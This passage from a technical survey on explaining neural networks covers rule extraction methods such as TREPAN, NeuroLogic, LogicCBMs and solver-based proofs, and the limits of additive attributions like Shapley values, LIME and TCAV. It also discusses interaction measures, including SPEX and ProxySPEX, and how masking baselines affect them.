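priority = share of inputs that reach the point × (1 − fidelity there)

TREPAN adds a question at a point that 10% of inputs reach and that has 60% fidelity (a priority of 0.04) before one that 40% of inputs reach and that has 95% fidelity (a priority of 0.02).

Trees limited to 15 questions each had fidelities of 85.7% to 95.9% on four datasets. On the task of finding protein-coding DNA, a tree with ten questions had a fidelity of 92.4%. A standard decision tree learned from the data alone used 155 questions and was slightly less accurate.

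TREPAN chooses each feature's value separately when it generates an example, so in medical data, an artificial patient may have symptoms that never occur together. It queries a classifier without examining its internals, so it works with any classifier but can't distinguish between two networks that reach the same answers in different ways.

### What "at least 5 of 10" costs

A single unit can represent "at least 5 of these 10 concepts are present" with ten weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.5. Expressing the same condition as conjunctions joined by "or" takes 252 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing 5 of the 10 concepts.

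No shorter list of conjunctions is possible. If a picture contains exactly five of the concepts, some conjunction in the list must be true of it. That conjunction must require all five, since otherwise it would also be true of a picture with only four. It is then false of any picture with a different set of exactly five, so each of the 252 possible sets needs its own conjunction.

| Condition | Conjunctions needed |
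|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 |
| At least 25 of 50 | about 126 trillion |

M-of-N notation reduces each row to one line. Because the concepts are interchangeable, the rule can state how many must hold instead of listing each combination as a separate conjunction.

Without M-of-N notation, a short explanation has to give up some fidelity. Suppose each of the ten concepts is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others:

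| Explanation | Conjunctions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 62% |
| Ten conjunctions that never give a wrong "yes" | 10 | at most 69% |
| "At least 2 of the first 5", written out | 10 | 75% |
| All conjunctions | 252 | 100% |
| "At least 5 of 10" | none needed | 100% |

The explainer has to trade off fidelity, length, and the expressive power of the language. Letting rules define new symbols makes the language more expressive. With symbols such as "at least 3 of the first 7", 30 short definitions are enough to express "at least 5 of 10" exactly. But a reader would have to keep track of 30 symbols that don't correspond to any familiar concept.

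A single M-of-N rule cannot express "grey or olive, but not both", which takes two conjunctions. Extending this condition to ten concepts, so that it holds when an odd number of them are present, takes 512 conjunctions. A language with an "exclusive or" connective can express it in one line, but the reader must then follow a chain of nine exclusive-ors. Craven and Shavlik counted the symbols in their trees because comprehensibility is hard to measure directly. Most of the field still relies on such counts, since studies with human readers are scarce, according to Stan and colleagues.

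### Rules over hidden units

In a deep network, layerwise extraction first explains the output through conditions on hidden units, then replaces those conditions with rules about earlier layers until only the inputs remain. Each replacement can multiply the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in four ways that require two earlier-layer conditions apiece. Substitution gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with six conditions each. If each of those conditions can also be met in four ways, the next substitution gives 64 × 4⁶ = 262,144 rules before simplification.

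Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid the chain of substitutions by extracting rules from one chosen layer. Their method, NeuroLogic, first turns units into hidden predicates, which are true when a unit's activation reaches a threshold. For each class, it picks the threshold with the highest purity:

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of other inputs below it

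If 90% of sad posts reach a unit's threshold and 80% of other posts stay below it, the purity is 1.7 out of a possible 2. NeuroLogic keeps the units with the highest purity for each class.

The second step records which hidden predicates are true for each input in the class. Each distinct pattern becomes a conjunction. With four predicates, the inputs might produce the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101, which together mean "p₁ and p₂, and either p₃ or p₄". Since real patterns are noisy, a decision-tree algorithm then reduces the conjunctions to a shorter set of rules.

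So far the rules contain only anonymous symbols, which the third step grounds in the input. For tabular data, NeuroLogic finds conditions on the input features that predict when each hidden predicate is true. For text, it masks a word and checks whether the predicate becomes false.

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with two layerwise methods, ECLAIRE and CGXPlain, on four small datasets. One was artificial, with a label that depends on the exclusive-or of two features. Two were breast cancer datasets, one labelled by the tumour's receptor status and the other by its type. The fourth, MAGIC, consisted of simulated telescope signals.

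NeuroLogic's rules are presented as the most concise, but the reported lengths don't seem comparable across methods. ECLAIRE's 392 clauses (conjunctions) for the MAGIC dataset are listed with an average length of 1,513 conditions, although the data have only ten features. Dividing 1,513 by 392 gives a more plausible 3.9 conditions per clause, so the figures for the older methods look like totals for whole rule sets. NeuroLogic's figures can't be totals, because its six clauses for MAGIC would then have only 3.6 conditions between them. The table shows total lengths based on this interpretation.

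| Dataset | Fidelity, CGXPlain | Fidelity, NeuroLogic | Total conditions, CGXPlain | Total conditions, NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10 | 73 |
| Receptor status | 94.7% | 92.7% | 22 | 21 |
| Tumour type | 89.1% | 92.0% | 28 | 10 |
| MAGIC | 91.5% | 90.8% | 12 | 22 |

NeuroLogic's clear advantage over the layerwise methods is speed. On the tumour-type dataset, it took about 2 seconds, compared with 285 for CGXPlain. Its higher fidelity on that dataset is less impressive than it looks, because only 8.7% of the patients have the less common type. A rule that always predicted the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, more often than the rules from any method in the comparison.

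The exclusive-or data also show a weakness of pedagogical extraction. A standard tree algorithm, C5.0, returned a single clause with 53% fidelity because it splits on one feature at a time, and neither feature is informative until the other is known.

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, on Twitter posts expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Rules over the last of its six layers labelled 80.58% of posts correctly, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. But two classifiers with these scores could disagree on up to 39% of posts, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. The rule set was also large, with 114 clauses of nearly five predicates each.

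The rules may lose much of their accuracy when words replace their hidden predicates. Grounding linked the main "sadness" rule in the last layer to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Using the words from NeuroLogic to detect sad posts gave an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard emotion dictionary. This score isn't directly comparable with the rules' accuracy of 80.58%, which covers all four emotions, but it suggests that the hidden predicates respond to much more than the listed words. Because NeuroLogic selects units that already separate the classes, its rules for the last layer describe only the final step of the computation. Its rules for the first layer classified only 39% of posts correctly.

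### Learning the gates

Rules are easier to extract when a network's inputs are already named concepts, as they are in the Logic Explained Networks that Ciravegna and colleagues described in 2023. After training, the method rounds each concept to true or false, records the network's answers in a truth table, and derives a formula from the table. A complete table has 1,024 rows for ten concepts and over a million for twenty, so the formula is manageable only if the network relies on a few concepts.

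LogicCBMs build the logic into the network instead. They extend concept bottleneck models, which usually compute each class score as a weighted sum of concept scores. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, add a layer of logic units between the concepts and the classes. Each unit receives two concepts and learns which logic gate to apply. Two true-or-false concepts have four combinations, and a gate gives an answer for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. As in Logic Tensor Networks, each gate has an arithmetic version. For example, "a or b, but not both" becomes

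a + b − 2ab

With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.82, and with 0.9 and 0.8 it gives 0.26. During training, each logic unit learns a weight for every gate and passes on the largest weighted result. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the logic units' outputs. One unit learned that a grasshopper sparrow is mainly grey or has an olive belly, but not both.

| Model | Birds | Animals | CIFAR100 (everyday pictures) |
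|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of concepts | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| LogicCBM, 8 simpler gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

Vemuri and colleagues attribute the drop with eight gates to the loss of the more expressive ones, such as exclusive-or. However, the smaller model did worse on birds than a plain weighted sum, even though one of its gates passes a concept through unchanged. Some of the drop must therefore come from how the logic layer is built or trained.

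On artificial data with known rules, a LogicCBM learned the correct gates. For an exclusive-or of three concepts, it found the three-symbol formula, while an earlier method limited to "and", "or" and "not" had to list the separate cases. When Vemuri and colleagues trained a LogicCBM and a Logic Explained Network on the correct concept labels for the bird pictures, the LogicCBM reached 64% accuracy and the Logic Explained Network 51%.

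The gates are harder to interpret on real pictures. Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so "grey" and "olive belly" may share a gate only by chance. Each class score also sums many gates, so the few with the largest weights only approximate it. Unlike a rule fitted afterwards, the gates a LogicCBM displays are ones it uses to make its predictions. But LogicCBMs have to be trained as new models, so they don't explain a network that already exists.

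### Rules with a proof

The fidelity figures so far come from samples, and a rule that matches the network on every test picture may still fail on the next one. Solver-based methods can rule this out for part of the input space. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define a logical explanation of class c as a formula φ that is true of at least one input and satisfies

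for every possible input x: if φ(x), then the network outputs c

To find such a formula, the method starts from one example and sets up three statements: how the network computes its output, that the input is this example, and that the output is some class other than c. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true, proves that these statements contradict each other. The method then uses the proof to derive a looser condition on the input that still contradicts the third statement, and this condition is the explanation.

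For example, suppose a network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and one hidden unit that outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. The network reports "high risk" when the unit's output exceeds 0.5. For a patient with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the output is 0.7. A valid explanation is

a + b > 1.5

Some earlier solver-based methods could only give a separate range for each input, such as a ≥ 0.8 and b ≥ 0.75. These ranges also guarantee "high risk", but no such pair of ranges can cover more than half of the region where a + b exceeds 1.5. Arithmetic conditions therefore also involve a trade-off between length and expressive power.

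The search is difficult because each hidden unit can be active or inactive. The deepest networks in the study had 14 layers of 50 units, which allows up to 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations. A direct encoding never finished within the time limit on networks with more than four layers. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the search by fixing units in the state they have for the chosen example. They add these states to the explanation as conditions, so the guarantee still applies to the original network. A hybrid version leaves a unit free if its state changes between the example and a similar input with a different label. With time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation, the new versions handled much deeper networks, though some runs timed out.

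On small networks that predict heart-attack risk, fixing all the units made the explanations broader. Every explanation from the unrestricted encoding lay inside the corresponding one from the version with all units fixed.

But these formulas are hard to read because they can take up megabytes and, for images, refer to pixels instead of concepts. Kolárik and colleagues make them easier to use by drawing pictures, such as one showing how far each pixel of a handwritten digit could darken without changing the label. The proof also covers only inputs that satisfy the formula, so the network's behaviour on other inputs remains unexplained. The networks in their main experiments had fewer than 200,000 weights, compared with DistilBERT's 66 million parameters.

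### Rules that people supply

Concept induction uses background knowledge to name single units. Such knowledge can also provide the whole rule, so that only the concepts have to come from the network. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, demonstrated this with three networks that each recognise one type of toy train with about 99% accuracy. They wrote an ontology, a set of logical definitions of concepts and their relations. It includes these definitions:

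- A long freight train is a train that is both a long train and a freight train.
- A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.

Each concept has its own probe, trained on 1,000 labelled pictures. A reasoning program takes the concepts that the probes detect in a new picture and finds a smallest set of facts and definitions that implies the network's answer. For one picture, the probes detected "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train". The justification for the network's answer, "type B", was therefore that the train is a long freight train.

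For 85.5% to 94.2% of pictures, depending on the network, every justification used only correctly detected concepts, meaning concepts that were true of the picture. But De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite state that the justifications don't necessarily represent how the network reached its output. The ontology contains the same definitions that determined the labels in the training data, so its rules will fit any accurate network, however that network works.

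Concepts relevant to a network's task were usually easier to detect in its activations than irrelevant ones, and none of the three networks yielded a usable probe for "open-roof car", which was irrelevant to all of their tasks. However, "long train" was detectable in the type C network even though the definition of type C doesn't depend on length. Most type C trains in the data happened to be long. A justification that mentioned length could therefore be true of the train without describing how the network classified it.

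Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, let experts write several rules and then choose the one that best fits each picture. Their system, FLUENT, combines the network's label with the outputs of separate concept detectors, and allows for how often each of them is wrong. The score of a rule is

P(predicted label | the rule's class) × Σ Π P(detector output | true concept) × P(true concept)

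The sum runs over all combinations of concepts that satisfy the rule, and the product over the concepts it mentions.

Suppose two kinds of bee differ only in whether they have dense hair on their hind legs. The network labels a picture "bumble bee", the kind without the hair, but the detector reports dense hair. The network gives this label to 90% of bumble bees and 10% of hairy-legged bees. The detector reports dense hair on 95% of the bees that have it and 5% of those that don't, and half of all bees have it. The scores are

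bumble bee rule: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225

hairy-legged bee rule: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0475

FLUENT would therefore select the rule for hairy-legged bees, with a confidence of 68%, to accompany a picture that the network labelled "bumble bee".

Such conflicts were common in the experiments. On artificial pictures, one weak network chose the right label 39.0% of the time, while the labels implied by the selected rules were right 85.3% of the time. The two must have disagreed on at least 46.3% of the pictures, so the rules' fidelity was at most 53.7%. On photographs of bees, the implied labels were less accurate than the network's own for all 12 networks in the study. One network was right on 99.7% of photographs and its selected rules on 85.8%, so their fidelity was at most 86.1%. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the selected rule is an interpretation of the evidence in the experts' terms,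 not a reconstruction of the network's reasoning.

A supplied rule justifies an output if the concepts are present, the experts accept the rule, and the rule implies the label the network gave. It describes how the network reached that output only if the later layers also use those concepts and combine them as the rule does. A justification may be enough for a student learning to identify bees, but an engineer trying to find out why the network confuses two species in poor light needs the description. A correct entomological rule could lead the engineer to examine hairs that the network never used.

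## How approximation loses interactions between concepts

Rules show how concepts combine. Many widely used explanations instead give each concept, or each part of the input, one number for its share of the output. For a picture of a zebra, such an explanation might assign 0.5 to "horse-like" and 0.5 to "striped". These additive explanations are easy to read, but the same two numbers fit networks that combine the concepts in very different ways.

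### Different logic, same scores

Let v(T) be the network's output when only the concepts in the set T are present. The interaction of a set of concepts S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. For two concepts A and B, this becomes

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

Suppose the "zebra" output is 0 for a sofa, 0.2 for a brown horse, 0.1 for a striped cushion and 0.9 for a zebra. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, so two thirds of the zebra's score arises only because both concepts are present. For three or more concepts, the formula also subtracts the interactions within smaller groups of those concepts.

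The Shapley value, from game theory, is the usual way to reduce such effects to one number per concept. A concept's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that concept is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time. The table compares four ways of combining two concepts.

| Combination | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction |
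|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B, but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

Under "or", the first concept added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, the average over both orders. Under "and", the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, which gives the same average. The exclusive-or is worse, because both concepts get 0 although the output depends on nothing else. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) explain the pattern with an older theorem, which states that Shapley values divide each interaction evenly among its members. Under the exclusive-or, each concept has a separate effect of 1 and receives half of the interaction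 of −2, so its total is 0.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for the parts of an input. LIME switches parts of the input on and off and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. If all four combinations in the table count equally, the best weighted sum for "and" is

−0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

where A and B are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The sum gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 where the network gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it is wrong by 0.25 every time. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the output's variance that the sum explains:

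R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance = 1 − 0.0625/0.1875 = 2/3

The best sum for "or" also explains two thirds of the variance, again with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. For exclusive-or, the best sum is a constant 0.5, which explains none of the variance.

The figure of two thirds depends on how common the concepts are. If each appears in one picture in ten, independently of the other, the best weighted sum explains 18% of the variance of "and" but 95% of the variance of "or". "And" also gets harder to approximate as the number of concepts grows. With n independent concepts, each present in half the pictures, the best sum explains n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance, which is 43% for three concepts and 1% for ten.

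A cut-off can recover some of what the sum loses. The fitted sum for "and" exceeds 0.5 only when both concepts are present, so "sum above 0.5" reproduces the function. The same cut-off works for "or", whose fitted sum has a constant of +0.25. The two sums differ only in their constants, so a reader who looks only at the weights will miss the difference between "and" and "or". No choice of constant or cut-off lets the fitted sum reproduce exclusive-or.

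Additive scores can even reverse the sign of a part's separate effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) discusses a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". As an invented example, suppose a network's sentiment score is 0 with both words masked, −0.5 with only "never" visible, −1 with only "fails" visible and 1 with both visible. The Shapley values are then 0.75 for "never" and 0.25 for "fails", although each word on its own makes the score more negative. The combined score is positive because of the interaction between the words, which is 2.5.

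### Sensitivities, degrees and cut-offs

TCAV works with concepts inside the network, but it can miss interactions too, because it only counts how often a small step towards a concept raises the output. For example, one network might output the sum of "horse-like" and "striped", and another their product. On pictures of zebras, where both concepts have positive values, a small increase in either concept raises the output of both networks. TCAV therefore gives both concepts a score of 1 in both networks.

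Testing the networks on pictures with only one concept would distinguish them. For a brown horse with a stripe value of 0, increasing "horse-like" raises the sum but leaves the product at 0. However, TCAV normally uses pictures of the category under study, in this case zebras, which have both concepts.

Fuzzy logic does include an "and", but it calculates the result from two separate degrees of truth. Suppose a probe gives "horse-like" a degree of 0.5 for each of 100 pictures, another gives "striped" 0.5, and both are right about the totals, so that 50 pictures show something horse-like and 50 show something striped. The number that show both could be anything from 0 to 50. Each common version of "and" amounts to a different guess:

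| Version of "and" | Result for 0.5 and 0.5 | Pictures assumed to show both |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the smaller of a and b | 0.5 | 50, the greatest possible overlap |
| Product: ab | 0.25 | 25, as if the concepts were independent |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0, the least possible overlap |

No formula that uses only the degrees of the two concepts can be right in every case. If "striped" has a degree of 0.5, so does "not striped". "Striped and striped" should then have a degree of 0.5 and "striped and not striped" a degree of 0, but the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. The formula would also have to include how often the concepts occur together, which someone could estimate by training another probe on "horse-like and striped" as a single concept. The choice of formula matters less when the probes are confident. For degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, the three versions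 give 0.8, 0.72 and 0.7.

Many rule-extraction methods round each concept's degree to present or absent. Suppose a unit fires when the sum of two concepts' degrees exceeds 0.7. A picture with degrees of 0.4 and 0.4 makes the unit fire, but a cut-off of 0.5 marks both concepts as absent. Any rule over the rounded concepts must treat this picture like one that contains neither concept, such as a picture of a sofa.

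If all pairs of degrees between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best rule over the rounded concepts is "A or B", with a fidelity of 91.5%. Among the pictures marked as having neither concept, 18% still make the unit fire. A cut-off of 0.35 would mark all of these as having at least one concept, but would reduce the fidelity of "A or B" to about 88%, because more pictures with one faint concept would satisfy the rule without making the unit fire.

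The kind of interaction also varies between pictures. The next table applies the interaction formula to this unit. The output is 1 when the unit fires, and any removed concept has a degree of 0.

| Degree of A | Degree of B | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The unit behaves like "and" when both concepts are faint, like "or" when both are strong, and like a detector for A alone when B is nearly absent. An interaction measured on one picture, if reported as the network's rule, will therefore be wrong for pictures in the other two cases.

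### How sparse are interactions in trained networks?

These losses would matter little if trained networks mostly added up the separate effects of their inputs, but would be hopeless to repair if every combination of inputs had its own effect, since even ten inputs have 1,024 subsets. To find out how networks combine inputs, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has applied the interaction formula to many of them. The group uses parts of the input, such as words or image patches, in place of concepts. To calculate v(T), they keep the parts in T and replace the others with a baseline value, such as the average over the dataset.

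Ren, Li and colleagues proved that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of an input. The output for a set of visible parts is the sum of I(S) over all its subsets S. This holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because the formula only rewrites 1,024 outputs as 1,024 interactions, but they present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. On data about television news, they report a mean squared error of 130.8 for Shapley values in one network and practically zero for their own method, but the near-zero error follows from the algebra alone.

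Ren, Li and colleagues examined whether most interactions are close to zero and found that 10 to 100 were enough to approximate the output of most networks they tried. They also tested the method on functions whose interactions were known, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each product is an "and" of binary inputs. The strongest interactions it found matched the true products perfectly, while those found by an older index based on Shapley values had an average overlap score of 0.61.

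A later paper from the group, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), proves that interactions must be sparse under three conditions:

- No set above a certain size has an interaction.
- On average, the network becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
- Confidence doesn't fall too steeply as parts disappear. If u(m) is the average rise in output with m parts visible, then u(m′) must be at least (m′/m)^p × u(m) for any smaller number m′.

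In the experiments, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. With p = 1.5, hiding half the parts must leave at least 35% of the rise.

Ren, Gao and colleagues measured interactions between ten words in each of 1,000 sentences, using three language models. They counted an interaction as salient if its size was more than 5% of that of the largest interaction. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, the models had on average 29, 30 and 51 salient ones, well below the theoretical limits of 184 to 293. But the standard deviation for the model with the lowest average was 52, so some sentences must have had far more. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences broke the second condition, and these averaged 43 to 80 salient interactions.

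The theory also has clear exceptions. Interactions aren't sparse when the task is to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones, because the answer depends on every item. Random noise in the output is another problem, since I(S) adds up 2^|S| outputs. If each output has an independent error of about 0.01, the interaction of ten words has an error of about 0.32.

### Do these interactions mean anything?

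Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise the worry that I(S) might be just a mathematical transformation, so they looked for properties that an arbitrary rewriting wouldn't have. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions, and a dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones across inputs of the same category. When two networks learned the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, with the highest shares for the strongest interactions. The overlap for randomly chosen sets was usually below 5%.

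This is good evidence that the strongest interactions reflect the task, but weaker evidence about their exact sizes. Ren, Li and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same design but different starting weights, using a similarity score that is 1 if every interaction has the same strength in both networks. For one design, the score was only 0.28 to 0.40 across three datasets. Training the networks to resist deliberately misleading inputs raised it to between 0.45 and 0.57.

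Interactions also became less consistent when Li and Zhang added wrong labels or noise to the training data. In a third experiment, they coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red. Networks trained on these pictures had much weaker interactions between patches, presumably because one patch of colour was enough to give the answer. A lack of interaction may therefore mean that a network relies on a shortcut.

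The number of interactions also depends on the language used to express them. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for "sky", the formula for I(S) produces 1,023 nonzero interactions, half a page of arithmetic for a single "or". In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) therefore introduce a second kind of term:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N without L), summed over all subsets L of S

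Here N is the set of all parts of the input, and S is not empty. An "and" term contributes to the output only when all its members are visible, while an "or" term contributes when at least one is. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so the two words form an "or" term.

The method divides the output into a part for "and" terms and a part for "or" terms, choosing the division that minimizes the total size of all terms. It can also ignore small errors, up to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs. The result is shorter, but it is no longer the only exact description. For example, "A or B" can be written as one "or" term or as A plus B minus "A and B".

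A third option is to build functions from parities, where a parity is whether the number of visible parts in a set is odd or even. The table shows how many terms each language needs to express three functions of ten inputs, counting a constant as a term.

| Function of ten inputs | "And" terms | "Or" terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| At least one is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
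| An odd number are present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

Whether a network is found to have few interactions therefore depends partly on which terms are used to describe it. Sparsity in "and" and "or" terms is the most useful kind for someone who wants to write rules, since people rarely reason in parities.

### Which interactions are easy to learn

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, study how the interaction between two parts of an input depends on which other parts are visible. For parts i and j, they calculate how much the presence of j changes the effect of i, and average this over all sets of m other visible parts. They call this average the interaction of order m. In a picture of a bird, a low-order interaction between two patches of the head is measured with almost nothing else visible, and a high-order one with nearly the whole bird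 visible.

Interactions were strong when less than about a tenth or more than nine tenths of the other parts were visible, and weak when about half were. This pattern was the same in image classifiers, language models, networks for three-dimensional shapes and networks for tabular data. It appeared by the tenth round of training and persisted.

This is consistent with the finding that large sets rarely interact, because the two studies define "order" differently. Ren, Gao and colleagues count the members of the interacting set, whereas Deng and colleagues count the visible parts around a pair. A pair's interaction in a given context is the sum of I(S) over every set S that consists of the pair and zero or more parts of that context. A high-order interaction in Deng and colleagues' sense can therefore be the sum of many small sets' interactions.

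The proposed explanation is the number of possible contexts. With 22 inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 20 and 184,756 of size 10. Deng and colleagues show that, if the training signals from different contexts are zero on average, the signal for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m)

so signals in the middle largely cancel. The predicted curve fits the measurements well, but only after they replace the number of inputs n with a much smaller effective number.

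The same averaging affects the measurement. If two patches have an interaction of +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, the average is 0, even though they interact strongly in every context. A weak average at middle orders may therefore mean that the interactions are inconsistent rather than absent. An inconsistent interaction is harder to express as a rule than a weak one, because the rule needs extra conditions that state when the effect is positive.

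Deng and colleagues also changed the training objective to favour interactions of particular orders. Networks that relied on low-order interactions generalised better to new data and were more robust to misleading inputs, while those that relied on high-order ones fitted their training data more closely. Short rules may therefore be suited to describing the more reliable part of what a network learns.

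### Long texts and language models

A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words that could interact. Methods that calculate each interaction separately become impractical at about 20 inputs, but Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to handle about 1,000.

SPEX describes the output with parity terms, which amplify noise less than "and" terms do, and assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of these terms matter. It uses an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that lets a receiver repair a corrupted message, to choose which words to mask. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies the sets of words responsible, without searching through all possible sets. One can calculate "and" interactions and Shapley values from the parity terms.

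On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than additive methods, as measured by R². One test used questions that require facts from several sentences, and people had marked those sentences in advance. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three marked sentences.

SPEX can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. 92.1% of the time, the model still wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", the combination typical of the original problem. The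 familiar wording probably led the model to answer as if the problem were unchanged, although the researchers didn't test this, for example by rewording the problem to avoid those words.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by using the fact that interactions tend to be nested, so that when three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. In two tasks, removing one member from a set with one of the strongest interactions gave another such set more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX trains a collection of small decision trees, which suit nested interactions, to predict the model's output on masked texts, and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

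ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than additive explanations did across four datasets. It kept nearly all of its accuracy with around 200 terms. That is very few for a text of several hundred words but still a long list for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. The trees also do badly when a large set of inputs interacts but its subsets don't, as in a parity function.

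In one experiment, the researchers switched off different combinations of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, and measured accuracy on history questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, interactions between heads of the same layer accounted for much more of the effect on accuracy in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones. Taking interactions into account when choosing which heads to remove also preserved more accuracy than scoring each head separately. A description of what each head does on its own would therefore leave out a good deal about such a model.

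### Masked words are not absent concepts

All these measurements depend on which value replaces an absent input. For example, a network might multiply two inputs, both equal to 1. If masking an input sets it to 0, the interaction is 1 and neither input has a separate effect. If masking sets it to an average value of 0.5, the output is 0.25 with both inputs masked, 0.5 with one masked and 1 with neither masked. The interaction is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and each input has a separate effect of 0.25. Changing only the masking value therefore reduces the measured interaction by three quarters.

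The studies used different baselines. Li and Zhang used the average for tables and some pictures, black for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Ren, Li and colleagues state that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and that the best baseline is an open problem. Their method adjusts the baseline, within a narrow range, to make the interactions sparser. This shortens explanations, but it also means that the sparsity comes partly from the method.

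Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. When ProxySPEX masks words at random, about half of a film review disappears. A high R² shows that the explanation predicts how the model responds to such fragments, but the model may respond differently to a full review.

The units are a more serious limitation for translation. Ren, Li and colleagues call a set of interacting input parts a "concept", but the set has no name and need not correspond to any property that a person would recognise. Conversely, a recognisable property such as "striped" may not correspond to any single part. A zebra's stripes cover most of its body, so masking one image patch leaves stripes visible in the others. An interaction between two patches might reflect "horse-like and striped", the outline of a leg, or a pattern that continues from one patch to the next.

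Li and Zhang came closer to named concepts by using parts of three-dimensional motorbike models that people had already labelled. The light, front wheel and middle of the frame together raised the "motorbike" output in five examples. A reader can understand this interaction, but the labels come from the dataset, not from the network's activations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also identifies a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX. SPEX returns combinations, but the human annotations used to check it are a flat set, so a match doesn't confirm that people would combine the parts in the same way.

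To measure interactions between grounded concepts, researchers would have to remove "striped" from an activation vector while leaving "horse-like" intact, then run the later layers on the edited vector. The formula for I(S) would stay the same, but the accuracy of its result would depend on the method for removing a concept.

### What a guarantee costs

Interactions also make explanations harder to compute. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan based on 20 features of the applicant. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if, while their values stay fixed, no allowed change to the other features can reverse the decision. All 20 features together are always sufficient, so the useful goal is to find the smallest sufficient set.

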